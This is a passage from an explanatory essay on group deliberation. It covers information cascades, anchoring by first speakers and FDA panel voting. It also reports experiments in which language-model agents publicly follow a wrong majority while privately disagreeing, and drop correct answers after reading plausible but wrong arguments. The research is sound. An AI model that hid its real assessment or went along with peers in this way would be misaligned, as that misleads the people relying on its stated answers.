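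Suppose options A and B are equally likely to be right at the outset. Each member has a private signal, such as a test result, that is right two times in three. She sees earlier members' choices but not their signals. If the evidence is tied, she follows her own signal.

The first member follows her signal, so her choice reveals it. The second member makes the same choice if his signal agrees with hers. If it disagrees, the evidence is tied and he follows his own signal. Either way, his choice reveals his signal. Suppose both choose A and the third member's signal favours B. She knows of two signals for A and one for B, so she chooses A. She would have chosen A whatever her signal, so the fourth member learns nothing from her choice. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, so they also choose A whatever their signals.

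| Signals of the first two members | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 | Everyone chooses the right option |
| Both wrong | 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 | Everyone chooses the wrong option |
| One right, one wrong | 4/9 | The signals cancel out, and the third member is in the same position as the first |

If *w* is the probability that a wrong cascade eventually arises, then *w* = 1/9 + 4/9 × *w*, which gives *w* = 1/5.

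So a long sequence of sensible people ends up wrong one time in five, and adding more members doesn't change that. On average, only 3.6 members reveal their signals before a cascade starts. If 101 people with the same signals voted independently, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Better signals reduce the risk of a wrong cascade but don't eliminate it. If each signal is right nine times in ten, the risk is 1 in 82.

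Everyone in this example's cascade thinks A is more likely to be right, so nobody is withholding disagreement and a secret ballot at the end wouldn't help. Their private signals for B are never mentioned.

In 1997, the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published an experiment with the same odds. One urn contained two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and another contained two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters secretly chose one urn. Participants took turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and guess which urn it came from. The others heard each guess but didn't see the ball. Anderson and Holt paid participants for correct guesses, so they had little reason to guess wrongly just to fit in. Cascades formed in about 70% of the rounds where earlier guesses made one possible, and some of those cascades settled on the wrong urn.

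Participants sometimes trusted the ball they had drawn when, according to the theory, they should have followed the others. In 2007, Jacob Goeree and colleagues reported experiments with sequences of 20 and 40 people, in which cascades often broke and later cascades were more likely to be right. A person who trusts her own ball over the choices of others may lower her chance of being right, but she gives useful information to everyone after her.

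### When members can give reasons

A wrong cascade persists because members see each other's choices but not the evidence behind them. If each member also stated her own evidence, and the others believed her, a long sequence of members would almost always reach the right answer.

Even one remark can help. After two choices of A, the third member might say, "My test favoured B, but I'm choosing A because the first two did." The group would then know of two signals for A and one for B. If the fourth member's signal also favoured B, the evidence would be tied, and he would choose B, ending the cascade.

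However, she has no particular reason to say this. Her signal made no difference to her choice, so if somebody asks why she chose A, her honest answer is that the others did. She might instead repeat an argument she has just heard for A. The next member may then mistake her agreement for independent support, though it adds no information.

Reasons can also mislead, because people can easily overestimate the strength of a fluent argument. In Anderson and Holt's experiment, by contrast, everyone knew how strong the evidence from one ball was. Letting members explain themselves therefore removes the cause of a cascade only if they state their own evidence and the others judge it well.

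Multi-agent debate prevents the simplest cascades because every agent answers before it reads the others' answers. In later rounds, however, agents may still count repeated answers as independent evidence.

### A threshold for withholding

*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, a paper from September 2026, proposes a mathematical model of when a group can recover from a wrong majority. There are two options, one of them correct. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement, which may differ. A round works as follows:

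1. Each agent looks at what the others said in the previous round and finds the majority's answer.
2. If the majority's answer is the same as its private answer, it states that answer.
3. If they differ, it states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate. An agent that does this then adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*, the internalization rate.
4. Otherwise, it states its private answer.
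5. An agent that has stated its private answer may reconsider it. The more of the others disagree with it, the more likely this is.

In step 5, an agent that everyone disagrees with reconsiders with probability *ρ*. If it reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability *r*. The net correction rate is *g* = *ρ*[*r* − (1 − *r*)] = *ρ*(2*r* − 1). If *ρ* is 1 and *r* is 0.8, *g* is 0.6. If reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin, *r* is 0.5 and *g* is zero.

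Suppose that almost everyone in a large group is wrong, so the few agents who are right always face a wrong majority. A share *c* of them withhold the right answer, and a share *a* of those come to hold the wrong answer privately. The group therefore loses a share *ca* of its correct agents.

The remaining 1 − *c* state the right answer. Each statement leads some wrong agents to reconsider, which adds *ρr* correct agents on average. But the agents who spoke up also reconsider, because everyone around them disagrees, and *ρ*(1 − *r*) of them switch to the wrong answer. The net gain from speaking up is therefore (1 − *c*)*g*.

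The correct minority grows if this gain is larger than the loss, that is, if (1 − *c*)*g* > *ca*. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate:

*c*\* = *g* / (*g* + *a*)

With *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, *c*\* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The table shows the gains and losses for every 100 correct agents.

| Withholding rate | Lost through internalization | Net gain from speaking up | Correct minority |
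|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 48 | Grows |
| 0.4 | 20 | 36 | Grows |
| 0.55 | 27.5 | 27 | Stays almost the same |
| 0.7 | 35 | 18 | Shrinks |
| 0.9 | 45 | 6 | Shrinks |

The other agents read a statement only in the next round, so part of the gain comes one round late. The delay changes how fast the minority grows or shrinks, but not the threshold.

If agents never internalize what they say, *a* is zero and *c*\* is 1. The correct minority then survives almost any amount of withholding, because agents who hide the right answer still believe it and may state it later. At the other extreme, if reconsidering is no better than guessing, the minority cannot recover even if nobody withholds an answer.

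Withholding dissent does much less damage to a group that is already right. If everyone has the right answer and *g* is positive, there is no dissent to hide and nothing to prompt anyone to reconsider. This may help explain why studies disagree about whether discussion helps, because the same conforming agents could do well on questions that most of them get right and badly on questions that most of them get wrong.

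### Tests on nine language models

The researchers tested their model on teams of five agents, using nine language models. These included GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, and newer models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each team acted as a hiring panel and had to choose whichever of two candidates had more positive findings. The shared briefing listed three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Some agents had enough private findings to identify the stronger candidate on their own, while the others needed the team to pool its information.

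The agents first answered independently, then went through three rounds in which each posted a recommendation and could share one of its private findings. Each agent was also asked separately for its private answer and told that nobody else would see the reply.

The researchers compared two instructions and a condition with neither. One instruction asked for honest answers and told agents that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The other told them to value cohesion and that "publicly contradicting the group is costly here". Agents withheld disagreement least often with the honesty instruction and most often with the cohesion instruction. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate was above their own threshold.

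Models that reason at length before answering withheld disagreement less than the others, but their withholding was still above their thresholds under all three instructions. Their thresholds were low because they internalized the majority's answer so often. Switching reasoning off, or setting it as low as possible, in six of these models did not change withholding consistently. Internalization fell or stayed the same, and net correction and the gain from discussion rose in all six.

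The reasoning models also mostly shared findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, though it was worse at using that evidence. It still gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

The researchers repeated the tests on three other sets of tasks. The gain from discussion again fell as withholding rose above the threshold on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but the relationship was unclear on questions that required combining facts from several documents. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out one option. They withheld most on the medical cases, where even the crucial clue was weak compared with the shared description. So agents seem more likely to share strong arguments, and most likely to withhold weak ones that matter only in combination.

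These results are correlations, so the researchers also directly controlled whether agents withheld disagreement in four models. When the program replaced every public answer with the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the team's score depended on the public answers that the program had replaced. The opposite test, in which the program published every agent's private answer, is more informative. Only GPT-4o-mini gained more from discussion in that test. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

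Hidden dissent was not the main problem for those three models. The measure of withholding also counts any agent whose previous private answer opposed the majority and who then posted the majority's answer, even if new evidence had changed its mind by then. In most of the rounds counted as withholding in the reasoning models, the visible evidence and the agent's new private answer both supported the majority. Instructing agents to speak up honestly can't bring out dissent in those rounds, because the agents no longer disagree.

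A model's private answer to a separate query isn't necessarily what it "believes", and the results depend on how researchers ask. When they asked for the public and private answers in a single reply, agents appeared to internalize the majority's answer less, because their private answers had not yet moved to it. Estimates of net correction also varied with the way of asking, while the withholding rate was more stable.

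The fixed message format also limits these tests. Agents could share a finding but not argue about it, so the tests provide little evidence on whether a good explanation can overcome a majority. The mathematical model also does not account for the content of what agents share. It underestimated how often teams recovered from a wrong majority, because some recovered when a member shared a decisive fact.

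### Instability, conformity and persuasion

Language models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how much of the apparent influence in a debate comes from this. They had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, then studied 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, giving 5,200 cases of one agent answering one question.

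In each case, the agent answered again under three separate conditions. It reconsidered alone, or saw the other agents' answers, or saw both their answers and their reasoning. Hao and colleagues then classified the cases:

- **Instability.** The agent changed its answer when it reconsidered alone.
- **Conformity.** It kept its answer when alone but switched to another agent's answer after seeing the answers without reasons.
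- **Persuasion.** It kept its answer in both of those conditions but switched to another agent's answer after reading the reasoning. Hao and colleagues call this "reasoning-only peer adoption".

| Type of change | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | One wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Persuasion | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

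Instability accounts for 37 percent of all cases, more than conformity and persuasion together. A researcher who counted every change after a debate as influence would greatly overestimate how much the agents affected one another. On the same set of questions, however, the rate was about 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

The agent conformed in 29 percent of the 3,277 cases in which it kept its answer when alone. Some of these changes may still be due to chance. On another set of questions, identical calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22 percent of comparisons, so an agent might keep its answer once and change it the next time without any influence. The experiment also cannot distinguish between two of the three reasons for joining a majority, since an agent that sees four answers without explanations may defer to them or infer that they are probably right.

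Across all 5,200 cases, agents answered correctly 45.9 percent of the time after reading the reasoning, compared with 44.5 percent when they saw only answers and 42.2 percent when they reconsidered alone. Yet persuasion did slightly more harm than good, and conformity did the reverse. This is surprising if reasons are supposed to make discussion more accurate, but the persuasion cases exclude agents that had already changed their answers in one of the other conditions.

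Among agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49 percent had no peer with the right answer, and only 11 percent faced a majority that had it. When a right answer was available, agents were more likely to switch to it than to abandon it. After Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many others supported each agent's first answer, seeing the others' answers corrected 33 percent of wrong answers and made 24 percent of right answers wrong.

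Although individual answers improved, the group's decisions were no better than when agents reconsidered alone. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time both after agents reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also required 57 percent more text. *The Cost of Consensus*, which tested teams of ten copies of a small model over three rounds, likewise concludes that isolated self-correction did better than unguided debate.

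Hao and colleagues tested how easily an argument could mislead an agent by having one invented peer give a wrong answer. They used 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed especially easy to mislead, and varied only what came with the answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the colleague provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong answer | 64% | 20% | 23% |
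| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| The answer and general text that didn't address the question | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary debate would produce because the cases were not a random sample, so the comparison between rows is more useful. A plausible wrong argument misled all three models more than any other message. Empty text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely. Length alone may explain some of the longer messages' effect.

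Hao and colleagues also told the most conformist agents to think independently. These agents then adopted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and their accuracy did not measurably improve.

*Who Convinced Whom* proposes a finer test for separating these influences. An agent must answer after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning of its own, and the test measures the effects of each message's answer and argument separately.

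### Abandoning correct answers

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that debate can make groups of AI agents less accurate. They formed groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared a majority vote before discussion with one after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, debate lowered accuracy in all ten combinations. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it lowered accuracy in seven, and the accuracy of the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent. On school mathematics, debate raised accuracy in six combinations.

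In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, which resembles Asch's finding that a single ally makes dissent easier. The researchers also told agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize their payoff. This didn't reduce the changes from right to wrong, and in many cases they became more common.

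Wynn and colleagues describe these changes as a sign of social influence, but they did not measure how often agents would have changed their answers when working alone. Agents did so often enough in Hao and colleagues' experiment that instability probably explains some of the changes. An agent that disagreed with all the others may also have been less sure of its answer initially, since questions that divide models tend to be hard.

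Whether discussion does more harm than good also depends on how many answers start out right. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and discussion turns 10 percent of the right answers wrong and corrects 30 percent of the wrong ones. It makes eight answers wrong and corrects six, even though a wrong answer is three times as likely to change. Hao and colleagues studied only questions on which agents disagreed. Just 37 percent of the initial answers to these questions were right, so there were many more mistakes to correct.

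Debate can work better with stronger models. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, debate questions about cause and effect. When they initially disagreed, debate corrected wrong answers far more often than it made right ones wrong. DeepSeek-R1 more readily accepted the other model's answer, and Qwen3 was better at defending its own when it was right. With only two agents, neither faces a majority, so this result is evidence about persuasion more than conformity.

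Agents may also judge an answer by who gave it. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) reports that agents sometimes favour an answer because another agent gave it and, far less often, because they gave it themselves.

### How a slight bias becomes a consensus

A majority can also form around an answer that almost nobody strongly prefers. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this with an equation that physicists use for magnets, in which many small particles influence each other until they point the same way. Let *m* be the group's average position, from −1 if every agent chooses one option to +1 if every agent chooses the other. In its simplest form, the equation is:

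next *m* = tanh(*Km* + *b*)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. Here *b* is the agents' own bias, and *K* measures how strongly they follow one another. *K* rises with each agent's tendency to conform and with the number of others it sees. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, lowers *K*.

If *b* is 0.05, about 52.5 percent of agents choose the favoured option before seeing any other answers. Discussion raises this share to only about 55 percent if *K* is 0.5, but to more than 97 percent after five rounds if *K* is 2. A small bias stays small until *K* reaches about 1, above which each round amplifies the bias until nearly everyone agrees. In groups of the size that researchers usually use for debate, Okawa expects a gradual change around this value instead of a sharp threshold, and the change was gradual in her experiments with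 11 language models.

In her controlled tests, agents chose between two neutral symbols, or decided whether a man or a woman should do a particular task. At low temperatures, even a slight bias usually led to near-unanimous agreement. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek reached weaker consensus than groups of copies of any one of these models. But low temperature may produce some agreement without any influence, because copies of one model then tend to choose the same option. The bias grew after agents read each other's answers, which is better evidence that they influenced one another.

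These controlled tasks had no right answers, so they cannot show whether conformity made agents less accurate. Okawa also tested groups that recommended investments and groups that judged which of two AI responses was better. At low temperatures, the investment groups soon agreed on portfolios heavily concentrated in American shares, and both kinds of group performed worse. Combining agents with different temperatures reduced the bias and improved performance.

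Higher temperatures make agents less likely to settle on the same answer, but they do not give a group new information. On questions that a model usually gets right, more randomness could also add mistakes. Okawa's equation describes only the choices that agents state, so it applies equally to agents who have changed their minds and those who still privately disagree.

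## The influence of whoever speaks first

When members of a group speak in turn, the first speaker may have the most influence, even if she has no better evidence and no higher rank. This is an example of anchoring, in which opinions expressed early influence the outcome more than those expressed later. Anchoring can result from an information cascade, in which members see only each other's choices, but it can also occur when members report their exact opinions and take account of everyone else's.

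The term "anchoring" comes from research on individuals. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of numbers stop at either 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, so participants were wrong to let it influence them. Being influenced by a colleague's opinion can be reasonable, because she may know something. It is less obvious whether the first colleague to speak gets more than her share of influence, and whether that can happen only if the others are biased.

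### Taking turns to average

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, model a group that has to agree on a number. In the simplest version, members consider each other equally reliable, and each starts with a private estimate. The discussion then runs as follows:

1. The first member announces her estimate.
2. Every other member replaces his or her own estimate with the average of that estimate and the one just announced.
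3. The second member announces his estimate, which he has already revised, and everyone else averages again.
4. Once everyone has spoken, the group starts another round in the same order.

In many other models of deliberation, all members revise their opinions at the same time, so speaking order cannot matter. In an earlier model by Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, for example, members update their probability that a claim is true after seeing each other's votes.

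Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are estimating how many weeks a project will take. Ana privately thinks 14, Ben 28 and Cara 42, so their average is 28. The table shows their estimates during the first round if they speak in that order.

| Speaker | Announces | Ana's estimate afterwards | Ben's estimate afterwards | Cara's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Ana | 14 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
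| Ben | 21 | 17.5 | 21 | 24.5 |
| Cara | 24.5 | 21 | 22.75 | 24.5 |

In later rounds, they converge on 22 weeks. If Cara had spoken first and Ana last, they would have converged on 34. The same private estimates can therefore lead to group estimates 12 weeks apart, depending on the speaking order.

Ana gains influence because only she announces her original estimate, and Ben and Cara partly repeat it when they speak. By the time Ben speaks, he has moved from 28 to 21, giving Ana's estimate the same weight as his own. Cara's announcement of 24.5 gives half the weight to Ana's estimate, a quarter to Ben's original estimate and a quarter to her own.

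Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group always reaches a consensus, and that each speaker's original estimate counts twice as much as the next speaker's. In a group of three, the weights are in the ratio 4:2:1, so the consensus is:

(4 × 14 + 2 × 28 + 1 × 42) / 7 = 22

Ana has 4/7 of the influence, or 57 percent. Adding members barely reduces her share, because each new speaker goes last and has half as much influence as the one before. Even in a group of 100, the first speaker would have slightly more influence than the other 99 combined.

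Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also show that earlier speakers keep their advantage if members give themselves slightly more or less weight than the speaker. The same algebra covers larger differences. If each listener moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the speaker, each speaker has 1 − *w* times as much influence as the previous one. In a group of *n* members:

first speaker's share of influence = *w* / (1 − (1 − *w*)ⁿ)

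| How far listeners move towards each speaker | First speaker's share, three members | First speaker's share, ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the way | 57% | 50% |
| A quarter of the way | 43% | 26% |
| A tenth of the way | 37% | 15% |
| (Equal influence, for comparison) | 33% | 10% |

Members who hold on to their own opinions reduce anchoring, but the first speaker keeps some advantage as long as listeners shift their opinions at all.

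### Speakers who differ in reliability

In most groups, some people are better judges than others, and their colleagues have some idea which ones. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad simulated groups in which each member's reliability is high, medium or low, and members estimate each other's reliability with some error. A listener who thinks the speaker is equally reliable moves halfway towards the speaker's opinion. The listener moves three quarters of the way if the speaker seems one level more reliable, and a quarter of the way if she seems one level less reliable. A listener of low reliability adopts the opinion of a speaker who seems highly reliable, and a listener of high reliability ignores a speaker whose reliability seems low.

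Each simulation was run 100,000 times to count how often the consensus was closest to each member's original estimate. When the most reliable member spoke in the middle or at the end instead of first, the consensus was closest to that member's estimate much less often. The first speaker could also anchor the discussion when everyone else was more reliable, unless the gap was so large that they ignored her.

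Sorting people into only three levels of reliability discards information, so Hartmann and Rafiee Rad repeated some simulations with seven and ten levels. The finer levels allowed more accurate judgements of reliability, which weakened anchoring when the first speaker was much less reliable than most of the group and strengthened it when she was much more reliable. Anchoring did not disappear in any of these groups.

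### Rankings instead of numbers

Many groups have to choose between options, which they cannot average like numbers. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, therefore simulated about 75,000 discussions in which members ranked three options. Each member started with a ranking picked at random from the 13 possible, including those with ties. The groups had 3 to 99 members, who spoke in a fixed order for up to five rounds.

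After each announcement, listeners move to a compromise between their own ranking and the speaker's. Each speaker has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, which is the same for all listeners and measures her social influence. A listener chooses the new ranking with the lowest value of:

*w* × (distance from the speaker's ranking)² + (1 − *w*) × (distance from the listener's own ranking)²

Suppose a listener ranks three options in the order A, B, C, while the speaker ranks them B, A, C. On one of the three distance measures that Rafiee Rad and colleagues used, a pair of options adds 2 to the distance between two people's rankings if they rank it in opposite ways, and 1 if only one of them considers it a tie. The listener's ranking scores 4*w*, the speaker's scores 4(1 − *w*), and a compromise in which A and B tie for first scores 1. So the listener keeps her ranking if *w* is below a quarter, adopts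 the speaker's if *w* is above three quarters, and otherwise treats A and B as tied.

At the end, the group ranks the options by majority vote on each pair. The table shows how often a given member's original ranking was the closest to the group's, including ties. Because ties count for every member involved, the percentages for a whole group can add up to more than 100.

| Member | Groups of three | Large groups |
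|---|---|---|
| Speaks first, but doesn't have the highest weight | about 54% | 35–37% |
| Has the highest weight, but doesn't speak first | 63.6% | about the same as an ordinary member |
| Ordinary member (neither of these) | 25.4% | about 8% |

The 8 percent figure is close to one in 13, the chance that two randomly chosen rankings are the same. So in a large group, an ordinary member's original ranking has almost no effect on how likely the group is to end up with it.

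The advantage of speaking early also faded quickly. In groups of 51, the first speaker's original ranking was closer to the group's ranking than the last speaker's was, by 21.7% of the greatest possible distance. The second speaker's was closer by 10.5%, the third's by 4.8% and the fourth's by 1.5%. After that, position made no difference. The advantage roughly halved from one speaker to the next, as in Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's simpler model, which suggests that the same mechanism is responsible.

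### Speaking first and social influence

Across all group sizes, speaking first brought the group's ranking an average of 21.7 points closer to a member's own, while having the most social influence brought it only 2.4 points closer. Having the most social influence had a larger effect than speaking first in groups of three, but a smaller one in groups of seven, and it had no separate effect in large groups.

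The two advantages also reinforced each other. In groups of 23 or more, if the first speaker also had the highest weight, the group always ended up with her original ranking. The highest of so many random weights between 0 and 1 is usually close to 1, so everyone adopts her ranking immediately and nobody has a different one left to announce. If she speaks late, she has already moved towards the others and mostly announces a ranking she got from them.

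Random weights also make anchoring look stronger than it may be in real groups. About half the speakers have a weight above 0.5, so every listener trusts them more than herself. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues ruled this out, the first speaker's advantage fell from 21.7 to 4.7 points on their main distance measure. The remaining advantage was still five times the effect of having the highest weight. The simulations give good reason to think that speaking order can matter more than influence, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how willing people are to defer.

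### Anchoring and more orderly preferences

Some political theorists value deliberation because it can make majority decisions more coherent. Suppose three members rank the options A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle. Groups can avoid such a cycle if the options can be arranged on a line so that nobody considers the middle one worse than both of the others. People often see small, medium and large budgets this way. Theorists call these preferences single-plateaued.

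In simulations by Rafiee Rad and colleagues, deliberation made members' preferences more orderly, and more so when anchoring was strong. The researchers measured this order as the largest share of members whose rankings fitted a single line of options. After adjusting for group size, this share was about 23 percentage points higher in discussions where the group's ranking was closest to the first speaker's.

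This is a correlation, but one likely reason for it is that members copy the first speaker. If everyone does this, their rankings are almost identical and majority votes cannot form a cycle. Coherent preferences are therefore weak evidence that members understand the issue better, since they may only have moved towards the view of whoever happened to speak first.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues think that how much anchoring matters depends on the type of question. If no answer is correct independently of the procedure used to reach it, a group deliberates partly to give everyone an equal say. Anchoring undermines that equality and lets whoever sets the speaking order influence the result. If there is a correct answer, anchoring could even help, but only if the group can recognize its experts and lets one of them speak first.

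### Whether the members are rational

Both papers conclude that anchoring comes from the structure of discussion and does not require biased members. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call their members "boundedly" rational. Rafiee Rad and colleagues go further and claim that anchoring can occur "even among fully rational agents", though whether this is true depends on what rationality requires.

The averaging rule draws on the philosopher Adam Elga, who argues that someone who disagrees with an equally reliable person should give both opinions equal weight. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad acknowledge that other philosophers reject this view. In the ranking model, members are rational in the narrower sense that, if they move towards a speaker, they make the smallest change required by the weight they give her. The model does not cover whether they should move at all.

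Even if Elga is right about two people who have reached their opinions independently, his view does not justify Ana's next step in the example, which is to average Ben's announced 21 with her own 14. Ben reached 21 by averaging her 14 with his own estimate, so she is treating her own estimate as if it were his evidence. She could instead work out that Ben must have started at 28, since 21 is halfway between 14 and 28. Cara could do the same. If everyone did this, they would all know the three original estimates and could settle on 28, whatever the speaking order.

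Anchoring in the averaging model therefore does require a mistake. The members count one person's opinion several times because they hear it again in other people's opinions, but they aren't biased in favour of early information. Dietrich and Spiekermann's groups overcount widespread evidence in a similar way when they vote.

The first speaker has an advantage only because later speakers pass on her opinion as part of their own. If nobody announces a revised opinion, averaging in turn favours late speakers. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara wrote down their estimates and read them out unchanged, while still averaging each estimate they heard with their current opinion. After one round, Cara's estimate would count for 5/12 of the group's average and Ana's for only 3/12.

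Rafiee Rad and colleagues consider a version in which members wait until everyone has spoken before revising their opinions. They think it unrealistic, because people have limited memories and find it hard to resist influence. That is plausible for people, but a fully rational agent is supposed to lack those shortcomings. A rational member wouldn't have to wait either, as long as she remembered whose opinions she had already counted. The models describe ordinary discussion better than ideal rationality, since after an hour of talk hardly anyone could say how much of a colleague's view came from someone else.

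### Positions and arguments

In both models, members respond to the positions others state, and never learn a fact or change their minds because of an argument. In Rafiee Rad and colleagues' model, speakers announce only a ranking. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, speakers also give reasons, but listeners use them only to judge how reliable the speaker is.

Rafiee Rad and colleagues suspect that anchoring would persist if members exchanged reasons, because the first reasons might carry more weight. Whether it did would depend on how members combined the reasons. In the example of four members with seven arguments, everyone initially favours A, so it makes no difference who states a position first. If they exchange arguments and keep a running total, the order of the arguments doesn't matter either, because the numbers add up to the same total.

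However, order matters if a group stops before it has heard every argument. Suppose the four members adopt whichever option first gets three arguments ahead. If A1, A2 and A3 come up first, they choose A without hearing any argument for B, whereas they choose B if B1, B2 and B3 come up first.

Real groups seem to behave somewhat like this. From the early 1960s, the psychologist L. Richard Hoffman and his colleagues analysed recordings of groups solving problems. They gave each proposed solution a running score, adding a point for every favourable comment and subtracting one for every unfavourable one. Groups tended to adopt a solution once its score passed a threshold, about 15 in the early studies. A solution proposed early has more time to collect points, and the group may have, in effect, decided before anyone proposes a better one.

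Hoffman's score counts comments rather than distinct arguments, so members can push a solution past the threshold by repeating one good point. It is also hard to tell whether the comments persuade the group or members make them because they already agree. If they already agree, the threshold only marks when their agreement becomes visible.

### First advocates in human groups

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad wrote in 2018 that they had searched intensively and found no established evidence for the particular effect in their model, though they knew of many anecdotes and some suggestive research on company boards. The closest experiments concern "first advocates", the members who first propose a specific decision. A first advocate is not always the first to speak, since someone else may open with a question or a fact.

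In 1987, Timothy McGuire, Sara Kiesler and Jane Siegel compared face-to-face and computer-based discussion in groups making risky choices. Weisband's *Group discussion and first advocacy effects in computer-mediated and face-to-face decision making* (1992) made the same comparison, focusing on the first person to advocate a position. The comparison is useful because people at computers can type at the same time, so no one has to wait for the first speaker to finish.

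In a related experiment, each group had one high-status member and three low-status members. When groups met face to face, the high-status member dominated the discussion and was more often the first to make a proposal. Members who made the first proposal also had more influence than those who made proposals later. When groups used email, low-status members made the first proposal more often, and influence was more equal.

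These results fit the idea that early proposals matter, but they do not isolate the effect of speaking order. Members chose when to speak, and those who went first often had higher status. They may also have been more confident or better informed. Besides changing who goes first, electronic mail hides tone of voice and signs of rank. To separate these causes, an experimenter would have to choose the first advocate at random, as Rafiee Rad and colleagues did in their simulations.

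### Anchors from outside the group

Other researchers supply the anchor themselves, much as Tversky and Kahneman did with the wheel. *The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and de Dreu, 2018) reports three studies of groups making numerical decisions. Cooperative groups were susceptible to anchors. The effect was weaker when groups had to account for how they reached their decision, or when their members competed with each other.

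De Wilde and colleagues also tested whether an anchor works by quickly changing what each member prefers or by biasing the information that members later exchange. They found evidence for the first but not the second. If an anchor acts mainly on private preferences, it can affect the group even when no one suppresses any facts. A secret ballot wouldn't help much in that case, because the anchor would have shifted members' preferences before they voted.

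Discussion can partly correct for an anchor on some questions. *Are groups ‘less behavioral’?* (2017) found that anchors affected groups less than individuals on questions of fact, though they still had some effect. Groups and individuals were equally biased when they estimated probabilities and judged prices. A member who knows a relevant fact can correct the others, but nobody can look up the right price in the same way.

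One proposed explanation for the benefit of discussion is that members' own opinions act as competing anchors and dilute the effect of the experimenter's number. If so, the benefit may be smaller when one person dominates the group. The experiments are also only indirect evidence about first speakers, because the first speaker's opinion is itself one of the anchors that might compete with the outside number, so a group could resist that number and still follow its first speaker.

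### Votes on drug advisory panels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on whether to approve new drugs. Panel members used to announce their votes one after another. In 2007, the FDA began to introduce simultaneous voting because of concern that early votes were influencing later ones. Members now explain their votes only after everyone has voted.

The change let researchers compare the two methods on decisions with real consequences. The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord found evidence of herding, with some experts following earlier votes when voting in sequence. This usefully adds to the laboratory studies because the voters were specialists who had studied the evidence and discussed it at length.

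The method of voting may not explain every difference between the two periods, because the drugs and the panel members also differed, and standards for approval may have changed. Simultaneous voting also removes only the influence of earlier votes. The panel members have already discussed the drug by then, so whoever spoke first may have influenced the others. A unanimous simultaneous vote therefore doesn't show that they reached their opinions independently.

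### Early answers in debates among AI agents

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026), Pitre, Hou and colleagues classified what goes wrong when language models debate. They ran 7,300 debates on tasks including medical questions, financial calculations, ethical judgements and programming. The groups mostly had three, five or seven agents and used openly available models, from small versions of Llama and Mistral to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

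Of these debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Pitre and colleagues kept the 3,211 that lasted more than one round, because they wanted to study failures of interaction. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, then summarized how each debate failed and proposed three to eight labels, with evidence from the text. The researchers merged similar labels and grouped them into categories, partly using other software. One debate could receive several labels.

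| Label | Debates | Share of the 3,211 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 1,913 | 60% |
| Subtype: agents agree because others agree | 1,053 | 33% |
| Subtype: an early answer fixes the group's course | 571 | 18% |
| Subtype: agents stop despite incomplete evidence | 367 | 11% |
| Subtype: agreement hides an unresolved conflict | 153 | 5% |

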